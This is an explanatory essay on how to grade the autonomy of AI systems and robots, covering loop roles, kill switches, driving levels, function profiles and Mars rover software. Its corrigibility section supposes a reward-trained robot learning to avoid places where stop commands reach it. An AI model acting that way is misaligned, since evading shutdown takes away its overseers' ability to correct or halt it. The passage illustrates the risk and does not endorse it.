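# Degrees of autonomy for AI systems and how to define them for practical control

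## What autonomy, control and a kill switch mean

The autonomy of an AI system is the extent to which it acts without a person's involvement. A spelling checker that waits for a click before each correction has hardly any autonomy, but a program that trades shares while its owner sleeps has a good deal. Engineers, armed forces and standards bodies have tried to grade autonomy since the 1970s, and AI companies have recently started doing so too. A *grade of autonomy* is any level, score or profile that describes how autonomous a system is.

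Degrees of autonomy matter mainly because of control. People control a system to the extent that they can decide what it does, correct it while it runs, and stop it. A *kill switch*, the last resort, is any means by which people can stop a system from outside, whatever it is doing.

The vocabulary is unsettled. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition even of an AI "agent", roughly a system that takes actions as well as producing text. OpenAI's definition focuses on doing tasks independently, while Anthropic's focuses on a language model directing its own steps and tool use. The terms are easier to define using one specific machine as an example.

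### A robot in three places

A hypothetical robot prospects for minerals. It drives off, usually out of sight, chooses where to sample, drills, and reports what it finds. The same robot, with the same software, could work in three quite different places.

A quarry operator can see the robot drilling and can walk over to it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) already has a standard that defines levels of automation and autonomy for earth-moving machinery, including quarry machines.

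The operator of a robot in a desert depends on a patchy radio link. For an hour, the operator can see the camera picture and send commands. Then the robot passes behind a ridge, and nobody can see it or send it commands.

Mars is the extreme case. It is on average about 225 million kilometres away, and the signal delay makes it impossible to steer a rover by joystick, as NASA explains in its account of the Perseverance rover. For 28 years human drivers have instead studied the terrain, plotted a route as waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the plan to the rover to carry out. In December 2025 Perseverance made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along waypoints that a generative AI model had chosen from orbital images and slope data. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

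Whether the rover became more autonomous that week depends on where one draws the boundary of "the system". The rover still received waypoints and drove between them, much as before, but in the mission as a whole, a task had passed from people to a machine. Williams and Scharre illustrate the point with the Predator drone in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume for defence policymakers. The aircraft has nobody aboard, but a large ground crew supports it, so the system as a whole is manned. Williams advises stating the boundary before calling anything autonomous.

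### Automation, capability and reach

The prospecting robot lowers its drill, turns it for ten minutes and raises it again, the same way each time. Its choice of where to drill, however, depends on what its cameras show. Many engineers would call the drilling automatic and only the choice of site autonomous. ISO (2025), in a draft of its general robotics vocabulary, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* goes further and treats action without human intervention, by itself, as automation.

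Scharre, in his chapter of the NATO volume, finds no clear boundary between automatic, automated and autonomous machines. Williams tries to draw one. He says an automatic system turns a restricted set of inputs into a limited and predictable set of outputs, while an autonomous system may respond differently to the same inputs. But he adds that this difference is almost irrelevant to deciding how much human control is appropriate, since what counts is the level of human control. That seems right, because a drill on a timer acts without a person just as surely as a robot that picks its own drilling sites. The distinction does affect how well an operator can predict the machine's next action. The operator knows what the timed drill will do next but can only guess which site the robot will pick.

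*Capability* is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it to. It is distinct from autonomy, though people often confuse the two because they tend to grow together in products. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, point out that an agent with excellent benchmark scores still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much weaker agent can run by itself on simple, well-bounded work. A crude version of the prospecting robot that only took the ground temperature every hour could work alone in the desert for months, but a version that read rocks better than any geologist might still have to send a photograph and wait for approval before each hole. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a decision for the developer, and they want evaluators to measure it separately from capability.

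*Reach* covers the tools, permissions and physical means through which a system can affect the world. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* calls roughly the same thing "action space". Feng and colleagues call it "agency", and give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may do sums in the background all day without supervision, which gives it high autonomy but very little agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. "Reach" is the safer word because other writers use "agency" for the capacity to pursue goals. If the robot's owner fits a longer drill or gives it the code to the quarry gate, its reach grows and it could do more damage, but its autonomy can stay the same.

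Engineers and philosophers often mean different things by "autonomy". As Totschnig observes in *Fully autonomous AI*, engineers mean independence from human guidance and assume that the machine has a fixed goal. Philosophers usually use the word in Kant's stronger sense of giving oneself the law, which includes deciding what to aim at. A robot sent to find copper would be autonomous in the engineers' sense if it chose its own route. To be autonomous in the philosophers' sense, it would have to decide for itself to look for fossils instead. Totschnig argues that a sufficiently general AI might one day do this. From here on, "autonomy" has the engineers' sense, because questions of supervision and stopping arise long before an AI can choose its own goals.

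### Permitted and exercised autonomy

Even engineers disagree about what levels of autonomy should measure. ISO defines autonomy as an ability. Feng and colleagues define it by how far developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes it as something that emerges in use from the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the design of the product. Ability belongs under capability, which leaves two kinds of autonomy. *Permitted autonomy* is what the designers and users allow a system to do without asking. *Exercised autonomy* is what the system does without a person's involvement.

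Suppose the owner lets the robot drill up to ten holes a day without asking first. If it drills three on hard ground and then sends a query, it has exercised less autonomy than the owner allowed. If a counting fault makes it drill an eleventh hole on another day, it has exercised more, even though the permission was still ten.

Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, show that both permitted and exercised autonomy vary within one product. Permitted autonomy depends on whether users approve each action, which is the default, or switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. For exercised autonomy, Anthropic measured how long the agent worked before it stopped for any reason. The median was around 45 seconds. Among the longest one in a thousand stretches of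 work, the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Working time rose smoothly and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. The conclusion is plausible but does not strictly follow. Anthropic itself calls working time an imperfect proxy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner, and the number of users was growing quickly. The approval figures are more useful for grading systems, because they show that a grade fixed before release would not have suited both new and experienced users.

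### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each action. For example, the robot stops over a promising patch, sends a picture, and keeps the drill raised until the operator agrees. A person *on the loop* can watch and intervene, like the quarry operator who lets the robot drill without asking but keeps a thumb near the stop button. A person *out of the loop* has no part in the action, as when the robot drills behind the ridge with the link down.

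Scharre distinguishes the degrees of autonomy in nearly the same way, but he counts humans as out of the loop only when they are unable to intervene. When the operator has gone to lunch, nobody is watching the drill, but somebody could still stop it if alerted by phone, so Scharre would not count humans as out of the loop.

Each label applies to one function at one time, so calling a whole machine "out of the loop" mostly causes confusion. Scharre's example is the self-driving car, which finds its own way to a destination that a person chose. The Mars rover's engineers are in the loop for the route, because they approve it before it is sent, but out of the loop once the rover starts driving. The desert robot's operator goes from on the loop to out of the loop whenever the radio fails, even though the robot hasn't changed.

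The ISO draft also describes a semi-autonomous mode that fits none of the labels well. The operator's input and the robot's program act together, and either can override the other. The operator may take over the steering, for example, and the program may override the operator to avoid a collision.

### Stopping the robot

An operator in the loop does not automatically have a kill switch. He may approve a hole but have no way to stop the drill halfway down. A drilling robot can also have a button that cuts power to its motors even if nobody approves or watches its work.

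The definition includes the words "from outside" because a halt command that the robot's own planning software must read and obey is only as reliable as that software. A button that breaks the circuit doesn't depend on the software. Scharre describes the same arrangement in weapons that defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming missiles, which at least 30 nations had or were developing when he wrote. Human controllers supervise these weapons and can override them in hardware if the software fails or an attacker gets in, because they are physically beside the machine. The quarry operator is also close enough to do this, but the Mars team never will be.

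A kill switch also differs from what ISO calls a protective stop in that it need not preserve anything. A protective stop halts motion to keep people safe and preserves the program so that work can resume.

A kill switch must leave the machine in a *safe state*, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm. For the robot, that might be level ground, with the brakes on and the drill clear of the hole. Cutting the power on a slope could send it rolling if the brakes need current to hold. *Stop time* is the time from the start of a harmful action to its end, made up of detection, decision, transmission and halting. If the drill hits a buried cable, stop time runs from first contact until the bit stops. On Mars, the signal alone would take about twenty minutes, based on the figure in Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

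*Corrigibility* means that a system does not resist being corrected or switched off. A corrigible robot halts on command even when it is one hole short of its target. If training rewarded the robot for collecting samples, and halting reduced the number it collected, it might learn to prefer routes behind the ridge, where commands can't reach it. The kill switch would then be useless there, even though it was in working order.

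### What a grade is for

Whoever grades the robot's autonomy presumably has to decide how much supervision it needs, such as one person for each robot or one person for twenty. They probably also have to decide what kind of stop to require, such as a button, a radio command, or perhaps a timer that halts the robot when it has gone too long without a signal. Someone also has to be responsible if the robot cuts a cable.

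Some grades of autonomy were created for other purposes. According to Williams, a key reason for creating levels of autonomy was to help defence leaders and designers check whether their programmes were making systems more autonomous, as intended. A scale for tracking that progress may be a poor guide to how closely a system needs to be monitored. The ISO standard for earth-moving machinery aims, among other things, to support clear communication and provide a framework for specifications, but it sets no requirements for the machines themselves. Its levels are binding only when a law, contract or site rule attaches duties to them.

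Williams notes that legal responsibility may depend on who was in control, so we have to distinguish a pilot from a programmer. If the operator approved the hole that cut the cable, investigators would question the operator first. If the robot chose the spot under a standing permission, they would question the people who wrote and tested the site-selection software, as well as the manager who gave the permission.

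The second of these uses, choosing a stop, rests on a common intuition that the more autonomy a system has, the more reliable its kill switch must be. This is appealing because when fewer people check actions beforehand, more depends on being able to halt them afterwards. Some researchers go further. A 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy.

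A system's reach could matter more than its autonomy in deciding how good its kill switch has to be. Scharre remarks that a landmine and a toaster both work by simple mechanical switches, and both have humans out of the loop once someone has set them going. Nobody would ask for the same kill switch on each. Anthropic's data also suggest that reach could matter more. The company had its model Claude score nearly a million actions by AI agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are a model's rough judgements, and some of the actions may have been simulations, so they are useful for little beyond comparison.

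Owners often grant autonomy because the communications link is bad, and Scharre lists the ability to keep working without communications among autonomy's main advantages. But a bad link also makes any stop command sent over it less reliable. Across the three settings, the best available kill switch therefore gets worse as the need for autonomy grows, from the quarry robot to the Mars robot.

A robot's grade of autonomy does not by itself settle how much it needs a kill switch. The switch matters less if the people who approve or watch the robot's actions really control it, and more if they only appear to. Even a reliable switch is useless if the harm is over before the signal arrives, or if the robot has learned to stay out of range. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to require a switch based on the robot's grade of autonomy or on the damage it could do.

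## Grading autonomy on a single ladder of levels

The simplest way to grade autonomy is with a number on one ordered scale, or ladder, which runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. A quarry company that asks for a "level 4" robot and the supplier that quotes for one at least share a starting point, and a regulator can write the same number into a rule. The word "agent" can't serve this purpose because it has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which some users of AI agents misjudged when they had to take over.

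The best argument for a ladder is that it could prevent such mistakes if it marked the level at which responsibility passes from the user to whoever built or deployed the machine. Users would then know when they had to pay attention, and investigators would know whom to question first.

### Ten levels for undersea robots

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. They proposed levels of automation to counter what *Modeling Human–System Interaction* describes as the common view at the time, that a system was either automated or not.

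The table applies their ten levels to one of the prospecting robot's decisions, where to drill. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) gives a later nine-step version that leaves out level 9, and the table's descriptions of the other levels follow it closely.

| Level | What the computer does | Choosing where to drill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator picks a spot from the camera picture |
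| 2 | Suggests many options | The robot marks every patch it could drill |
| 3 | Ranks or narrows the options | The robot lists its best three patches |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The robot marks one patch, and the operator may ignore it |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves | The robot waits for a yes, then drills |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | The robot announces a site and drills ten minutes later unless the operator objects |
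| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The robot drills and sends the coordinates |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | The robot drills and keeps a log that the operator can request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it chooses to | The robot drills and reports only holes that its software rates as important |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The robot drills and takes no account of the operator |

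The change that matters most for control comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the robot acts only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. In the quarry the difference is small, because the operator is standing there. In the desert, a level 5 robot that loses contact behind the ridge waits for approval, perhaps until evening. A level 6 robot in the same place sends a message about its chosen site that the operator doesn't receive, waits ten minutes and drills. The operator nominally has a veto, but in practice the robot is working at level 7 or higher. A designer could fix this by starting the clock only when the operator's console acknowledges the message, but a buyer can't tell from the level number whether the designer has done so.

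Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the operator learns about the robot's actions. At all four levels, the robot chooses the site and drills without permission, so it is about equally autonomous in that decision. Reports still matter for control, because an operator who learns of a bad hole can forbid the next one. The ladder therefore combines who makes the decision and who finds out about it into a single scale. A robot that needed approval for every hole but never reported drilling problems would have no obvious place on it.

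Pilots, air traffic controllers and the psychologists who study them have argued for years over whether operators should stay in the loop. Sheridan says the debate is really about which level to use, not a binary choice. His levels improve on a yes-or-no answer, but like the loop labels, they don't specify whether anyone can stop the machine.

### Six levels for driving

The best-known ladder is probably the one for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in its J3016 standard. According to *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), the US road safety agency, NHTSA, adopted the same levels as its own categories.

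The levels depend on three terms. The *driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events. The *fallback* is what has to happen when the system fails or reaches its limits. Either a person takes over or the car stops itself somewhere reasonably safe, which is similar to the robot's safe state. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions the maker designed the system for, such as motorways in dry weather.

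At level 0 the driver performs the whole driving task. *Automated Driving* (Inagaki, 2017) lists the other five levels as driver assistance, partial, conditional, high and full driving automation. A level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 system handles both while the driver watches the road. A level 3 system performs the whole driving task in the conditions it was designed for, but the driver must take over if it cannot continue. A level 4 system is also limited to certain conditions, but it doesn't need the driver as a fallback. A level 5 system can drive in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

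The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for control because it moves detection, the first part of stop time, from the driver to the car. At level 2, in the summary by Inagaki (2016), the driver supervises at all times, decides when to switch the system on and off, and takes over at once whenever necessary. At level 3, the driver may look away and needs to respond only when the car alerts them. If snow covers the lane markings, for example, a level 3 car has to detect the problem and alert the driver. If it fails to detect the problem, it gives no alert, and a driver who is reading has no reason to look up.

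Responsibility also changes between level 2 and level 3. In March 2018 Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X, with a level 2 system, hit a motorway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened because he was not paying attention. A maker can argue this at level 2 because the driver has to watch the road, but the argument would be much weaker at level 3, where the maker has told the driver he doesn't need to.

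In a letter to SAE, Auto Innovators (2022), a US car industry association, complained that consumers and policymakers persistently confuse level 2 with levels 3 to 5, particularly over the driver's responsibility. This confusion weakens the argument that the ladder is easy to understand. Six levels may suit engineers, but drivers mainly need to know whether they have to watch the road. *Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* proposes giving consumers just two words, "driving" and "riding".

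Another weakness of level 3 is that the standard leaves the fallback to the driver. If the driver is asleep or slow to grasp the situation, the car may end up with nobody in control. This would be worse in the desert than on a motorway, because a level 3 prospecting robot that met too steep a slope behind the ridge would request help from an operator it couldn't reach. Like any robot on Mars, it needs the level 4 ability to reach a safe state by itself, so in this respect a higher level is safer for a machine out of contact.

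The SAE levels grade permitted autonomy. Canellas and Haga quote a clause in the standard that says levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect the manufacturer's intent. If drivers habitually read their phones in a level 2 car, its exercised autonomy rises but its level stays at 2. Like ISO's levels for earth-moving machinery, SAE's levels impose no requirements by themselves, but lawmakers have used them. When Canellas and Haga wrote, level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation, so manufacturers had a reason to describe a system as level 2 even if its users were likely to treat it as level 3.

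### The same ladder for AI agents

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, modeled a scale for artificial agents of every kind on the driving levels. Her example of L0 is a factory arm that repeats fixed motions even when the part is missing. An L1 agent supports a person, like a grammar checker that changes nothing without approval. An L2 agent does well-defined sub-tasks alone, like a robot vacuum cleaner that needs help with new obstacles. An L3 agent also decides when to hand control back, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. An L4 agent operates autonomously and continuously, as in a fenced warehouse, but people can override it. An L5 agent has no human oversight, like a digital agronomist that runs the planting, irrigation and harvest.

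Mirsky keeps the most useful feature of the driving ladder, the step from L2 to L3 at which the machine must start to recognise its own limits. But the SAE levels all grade one task, and Mirsky's examples come from six. The surgical robot is more capable than the vacuum cleaner, but it is hard to say in what sense it is more autonomous. The definitions also no longer specify the operating domain separately, and it appears only in phrases such as "in some conditions" and in the example of the warehouse fence.

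Some of Mirsky's own examples don't fit a single level. She argues that AI teammates should sometimes refuse instructions, as guide dogs do. She places a dog's refusal to cross in front of a car at L2 and its pulling the handler away from an obstacle at L3, so the same dog can change level during one walk. She also notes that grammar checkers now often correct errors without asking, yet she classes them as L1. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a program that makes a correction and then shows it to the writer is at level 7.

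*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) applied Mirsky's ladder to agents running on large language models. Each agent had an email account and a virtual computer on which it could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights. The paper still placed the agents at only L2, because although they could send email and manage files by themselves, they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owners. L3 requires an agent to monitor its own limits and hand over when appropriate, so getting stuck and waiting for help was not enough. Mirsky co-wrote the paper, so the low grade presumably does not come from misreading her scale.

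These agents needed substantial supervision even though they were graded only L2. They had great reach, and their grade was low because they lacked the ability to recognize when to stop and ask, not because anyone had restricted them. Reaching L3 could make them safer, since they would then have that ability. The agents ran on models from early 2026, and an agent with a newer model might reach L3 without any change in what its owner permits. A rule that required closer supervision at each higher level would then increase supervision just as the agent became better at asking for help.

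### Objections to a single level

In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board recommended that the Department of Defense abandon the debate over levels of autonomy. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) report in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that the task force's retired officers, technologists and academics unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems. The Board thought people often misread Sheridan's scale as meaning that a vehicle operates at a single level and that the levels are steps of increasing difficulty for developers to climb. It objected that many functions run at once in a real mission, that they keep changing, and that each can divide the work between human and computer differently.

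A single level cannot describe the prospecting robot's autonomy, because the level can differ between tasks and change over time. The robot may be steering round a boulder and reporting afterwards (level 7) while it waits for approval of its next hole (level 5) and adjusts its battery heater without involving anyone (level 10). The average is a little over 7, which describes none of these tasks. Two hours later, the robot may reach a buried pipeline, where the owner wants it to ask before every move, and its steering then drops to level 5.

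Bradshaw and colleagues add that "autonomy" can mean either *self-sufficiency*, a machine's ability to take care of itself, or *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control. These roughly match capability and permitted autonomy. The early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them do. Failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them, which Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, gives a machine more freedom than its competence justifies. Since a machine can be high on one measure and low on the other, they argue, it isn't always clear which of two machines belongs higher on the ladder. This is probably their most serious objection for control, because over-trust is the more dangerous error and a supervisor can detect it only by comparing the two measures, which a single grade merges.

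They also complain that levels give software designers too little guidance. That is a fair criticism of people who use the ladder as a design manual, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that Sheridan and Verplank never intended it as one. The critics' point about teamwork is harder to answer. A ladder divides the work between person and machine, but much of the work consists of keeping each other informed and helping each other. Canellas and Haga make the same criticism of the driving levels, whose names describe only what the automation does. The driver has to do the rest, which at level 2 is mostly watching, and people can't keep that up for long.

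Numbering the levels upwards can also suggest that higher is better. The Board complained that developers had turned descriptions from the 1970s into roadmaps. Sheridan himself reads much of the research as favouring a level between full automation and full human control. Theunissen and Suarez, in the NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, similarly show that for many tasks high levels of autonomy are not necessarily desirable. PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* notes that the SAE levels are not a linear progression and that a higher number does not necessarily mean a safer car. These are objections to assuming that higher is better more than to the ladder itself, though the numbering encourages that assumption.

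### One task in one domain

Specialists in how people work with automation debated levels of automation in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises. In the lead article, David Kaber noted criticisms of levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for outcomes, and offered a more detailed set of driving levels. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning thought the whole approach was nearing a crisis. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended it, arguing that adjustments to the existing model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Canellas and Haga report that Sheridan said he had never meant the levels as a prescription for design, and that he gave NHTSA's categories as an example of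 levels that did not suit their context.

Defenders of a single ladder can grade each task in a specific operating domain instead of the whole machine, which answers the objection that no system has a single level. J3016 already allows this, since one vehicle can have several features at different levels under different conditions. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the robot might be at level 5 for choosing where to drill on the mapped northern field with the radio working. Steering and drilling would have separate grades.

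Naming the domain also deals with much of the moment-to-moment shifting in a robot's level. When the radio fails, the robot has left its domain and should fall back to a safe state, so nobody has to work out what level it has drifted to. However, the domain has to appear beside the number. One robot may operate at SAE-style level 4 inside a fenced pit and another at level 4 across open desert, but the second is much more likely to meet a bystander.

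The claim about responsibility also becomes more credible, within limits. If a cable were cut, investigators could see from the entry whether the operator had to approve the hole (level 5) or not (level 7). But the level records only who was meant to decide. If the operator approved the hole because the robot's survey picture left out the cable, he made the decision in name only, and few people would put all the blame on him.

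That case also shows that even a single task may be too large to grade with one number. The robot had collected and interpreted the images on its own before the operator approved anything. The four-function model, on which Sheridan also worked, therefore has a separate grade for each of gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

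## Grading autonomy on several separate scales

A *profile* grades a system separately in several respects instead of giving it a single overall level. The case for profiles is that two systems can have the same level and still differ in the respects that decide how dangerous they are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) places two very different systems at 3 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5: AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that could use a web browser and other software. Both could carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. But AlphaGo could affect only the stones on a simulated board, so the worst possible outcome was a lost game, while a language model with access to someone's computer could delete their files. A rule based only on the level of autonomy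 would require the same supervision for both.

### Four functions within one task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided any task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, regardless of the other three. To drill a hole, the prospecting robot acquires information with its cameras and ground sensors, analyses the readings to map where copper is likely, decides where to drill, and acts by lowering the drill.

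The model is meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. Designers judge each choice mainly by its effect on the people involved, because automation changes their work as well as reducing it. An operator who used to pick drilling sites may now spend the day checking a robot's picks, which is probably duller work. Designers then also consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

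These tests can give different results for different functions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo applied the model to soldiers who each supervise several uncrewed vehicles. They recommended a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information, but treated how far to automate decisions as a separate choice. One reason to separate them is that a person can still catch a bad analysis before anyone acts on it, but it is too late to prevent a bad hole once the drill has gone in.

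The functions feed into one another, though, so the grades need to be read together. A low grade for deciding doesn't ensure much human control if the person who approves the hole has only the robot's own analysis to rely on, as with the cable missing from the survey picture.

### The prospecting robot's profile

The table grades one task, drilling a hole, in each of the robot's three settings. It assumes that the quarry operator stands nearby, that the desert owner worries about pipelines and wants to approve every hole, and that the Mars team plans each day's work in advance. The grades are:

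- 0: a person performs the function
- 1: the robot performs it after a person has approved
- 2: the robot performs it while a person can watch and intervene
- 3: the robot performs it and nobody can intervene

Grades 1, 2 and 3 correspond to a person in, on and out of the loop.

| Function | Quarry | Desert, behind the ridge | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 2: the robot surveys the ground, and the operator can redirect it | 3: the robot surveys out of contact | 1: the robot takes the pictures in the team's plan |
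| Analysing information | 2: the robot maps likely ore, and the operator can correct the map | 3: the robot maps and ranks the patches alone | 0: geologists on Earth study the data |
| Deciding where to drill | 2: the robot picks a spot, and the operator can veto it | 1: the robot drives back into radio range and waits for a yes | 0: the team picks the spot |
| Acting | 2: the robot drills, and the operator can stop it | 3: the robot drills unseen | 3: the robot drills long before anyone on Earth could react |
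| *What the drill could damage* | *People, vehicles, power cables* | *A pipeline, the occasional passer-by* | *The robot and the site* |

The four grades add up to 8 for the quarry robot, 10 for the desert robot and 4 for the Mars robot. By that total, the Mars robot is by far the least autonomous, yet nobody can stop it or the desert robot while they drill. The quarry robot scores twice as high as the Mars robot even though a person stands beside it.

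The Mars column also shows that distance doesn't affect the autonomy of every function in the same way. Nobody can intervene once the drill starts, so the team has a good reason to keep the analysis and the decision to itself. The desert owner makes a similar trade by letting the robot survey freely but not choose where to drill. Neither arrangement can be recovered from a total score, though both are easy to see in a profile.

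### What real Mars rovers do by themselves

Perseverance set the record for the longest distance driven on another world on 11 October 2026 (NASA, 2026). Gough (2026), in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, gives the distance as 45.22 kilometres and credits AutoNav, the rover's software for detecting hazards as it drives. Farkas (2026) makes the same point in the title *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself*. AutoNav photographs the ground ahead, maps it and chooses a way round the rocks. Driving between waypoints would therefore get a 3 for all four functions.

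A second program, AEGIS, picks rocks out of the rover's pictures and points an instrument at them without waiting for instructions from Earth. Scientists tell it beforehand what kinds of rock to look for, and it chooses targets within those criteria, so it scores 3 for deciding. People still choose where Perseverance drills for the samples it keeps.

So the same rover has quite different profiles for driving, examining a rock and drilling one. The consequences of a mistake probably explain much of the difference. If AEGIS picks a dull rock, the mission loses a little time. A badly chosen sample uses up one of a few dozen tubes, and the rover cannot put the rock back. Driving fits this explanation less well, since a bad enough mistake could end the mission, but AutoNav can stop and wait when it finds no safe path.

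The December 2025 drives, which followed waypoints that Anthropic's Claude models had chosen, are easier to describe function by function. The models ran on Earth. They did the analysis, which according to NASA included identifying features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and they proposed the route. Engineers checked the commands in simulation before sending them, so the decision gets a 1 for the route as a whole.

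It is hard to say how much that check covered. NASA says it was meant to ensure that the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software, which is narrower than checking whether the route was good. According to Anthropic, Claude also wrote the commands, so engineers had both the route and the commands to check.

The rover's software still compared possible paths during the drive on Mars, and NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that human planners use an animation of the drive to see why the rover chose one path over the others. "AI-planned" therefore describes a program on Earth and "self-steering" a program on Mars, and the grade of one could change without the other. The two drives totalled 456 metres, about 1% of the distance the rover had covered, so they are more evidence that the planning method can work than a change in how NASA runs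 the mission.

### The difficulty of the mission and the ground

The four functions describe who does the work but not how hard it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored a working group of government laboratories, military users and contractors that tried to grade both. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the group's results after 17 workshops. It gives the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle, though few engineers would call it highly autonomous. The group concluded that independence from people has to be considered alongside two other scales, the complexity of the mission and of the environment.

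The independence scale runs from 0 to 10. Around level 1, a person makes the decisions and supplies waypoints, interacting with the machine 66% to 95% of the time. Around level 4, the person approves decisions, and around level 7, they set strategic goals while the machine keeps them informed. At level 10, interaction approaches zero.

Mission complexity depends on things like the number of subtasks, the precision and knowledge they require, how much the machine has to work with others, and how much planning it must do on the spot. For the environment, the group proposed dividing the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would work. In the middle of a flat field, every direction works and the ratio is 1. If the prospecting robot can turn in ten directions among boulders and only two are safe, the ratio is 5. With no safe move, it is infinite. Huang and colleagues point out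 that the ratio misses some kinds of difficulty. A robot on a bridge may have only correct moves available, but a bridge barely wider than its wheels is still much harder to cross than a broad one. They therefore added a separate measure of the robot's clearance.

Risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine can do on any of the three scales. Suppose a robot can handle gravel slopes, and its owner sends it into a boulder field. Its independence hasn't changed, but the owner can see from the gap on the environment scale where it needs help. A person could steer it through the boulders and leave the rest of the trip to the robot.

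The group left the scale for the environmental ratio undefined and did not settle how to tell low from high mental workload in an operator. It also could not agree on whether the three scales were independent. People and machines may break the same mission into different steps, so its complexity could depend on who performs it.

The mission and environment scales also measure capability more than autonomy. A washing machine does act without a person, and it can do so safely because it has little to decide and its actions are confined to a steel drum. The example is a good argument against judging a machine by its autonomy alone, but it doesn't show that "autonomy" should include difficulty.

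### Four dimensions for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed four scales, each running from 0 to 5, for AI agents of all kinds, including those that exist only as software. Their autonomy scale adapts the driving levels. The other three measure *efficacy*, *goal complexity* and *generality*. Efficacy is how far an agent can perceive and change its surroundings. Goal complexity rises from pursuing a single goal directly to balancing many subgoals, and then to generating new goals. Generality rises from one speciality to every cognitive task that people can do. They used the scales to grade four systems.

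| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A system's autonomy affects how closely people should monitor it, and its efficacy affects how strict its safety requirements should be. Its generality affects whether rules for one industry are enough, since a general agent can carry a problem from one field to another.

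Goal complexity affects whether anybody can check a robot's work, even if its autonomy and equipment stay the same. A quarry operator who tells a robot to drill at a marked spot can see whether it did. If the operator tells it to find the richest vein within a month without disturbing the groundwater, the robot has to weigh speed against caution many times a day, and the operator may not know for years whether it chose well.

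Efficacy combines how much an agent can change within its environment with the type of environment, which may be *simulated*, *mediated* (the agent affects the world only through people) or *physical*. A system with limited powers in the physical world gets a 3, and so does one with complete control of a simulation. For example, a robot that can only nudge pebbles gets the same grade as a program that controls every object in a video game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grades as rough initial guidance and say the environments may need to be weighted differently for particular uses. They also suggest adding the speed, scale and reversibility of an agent's actions.

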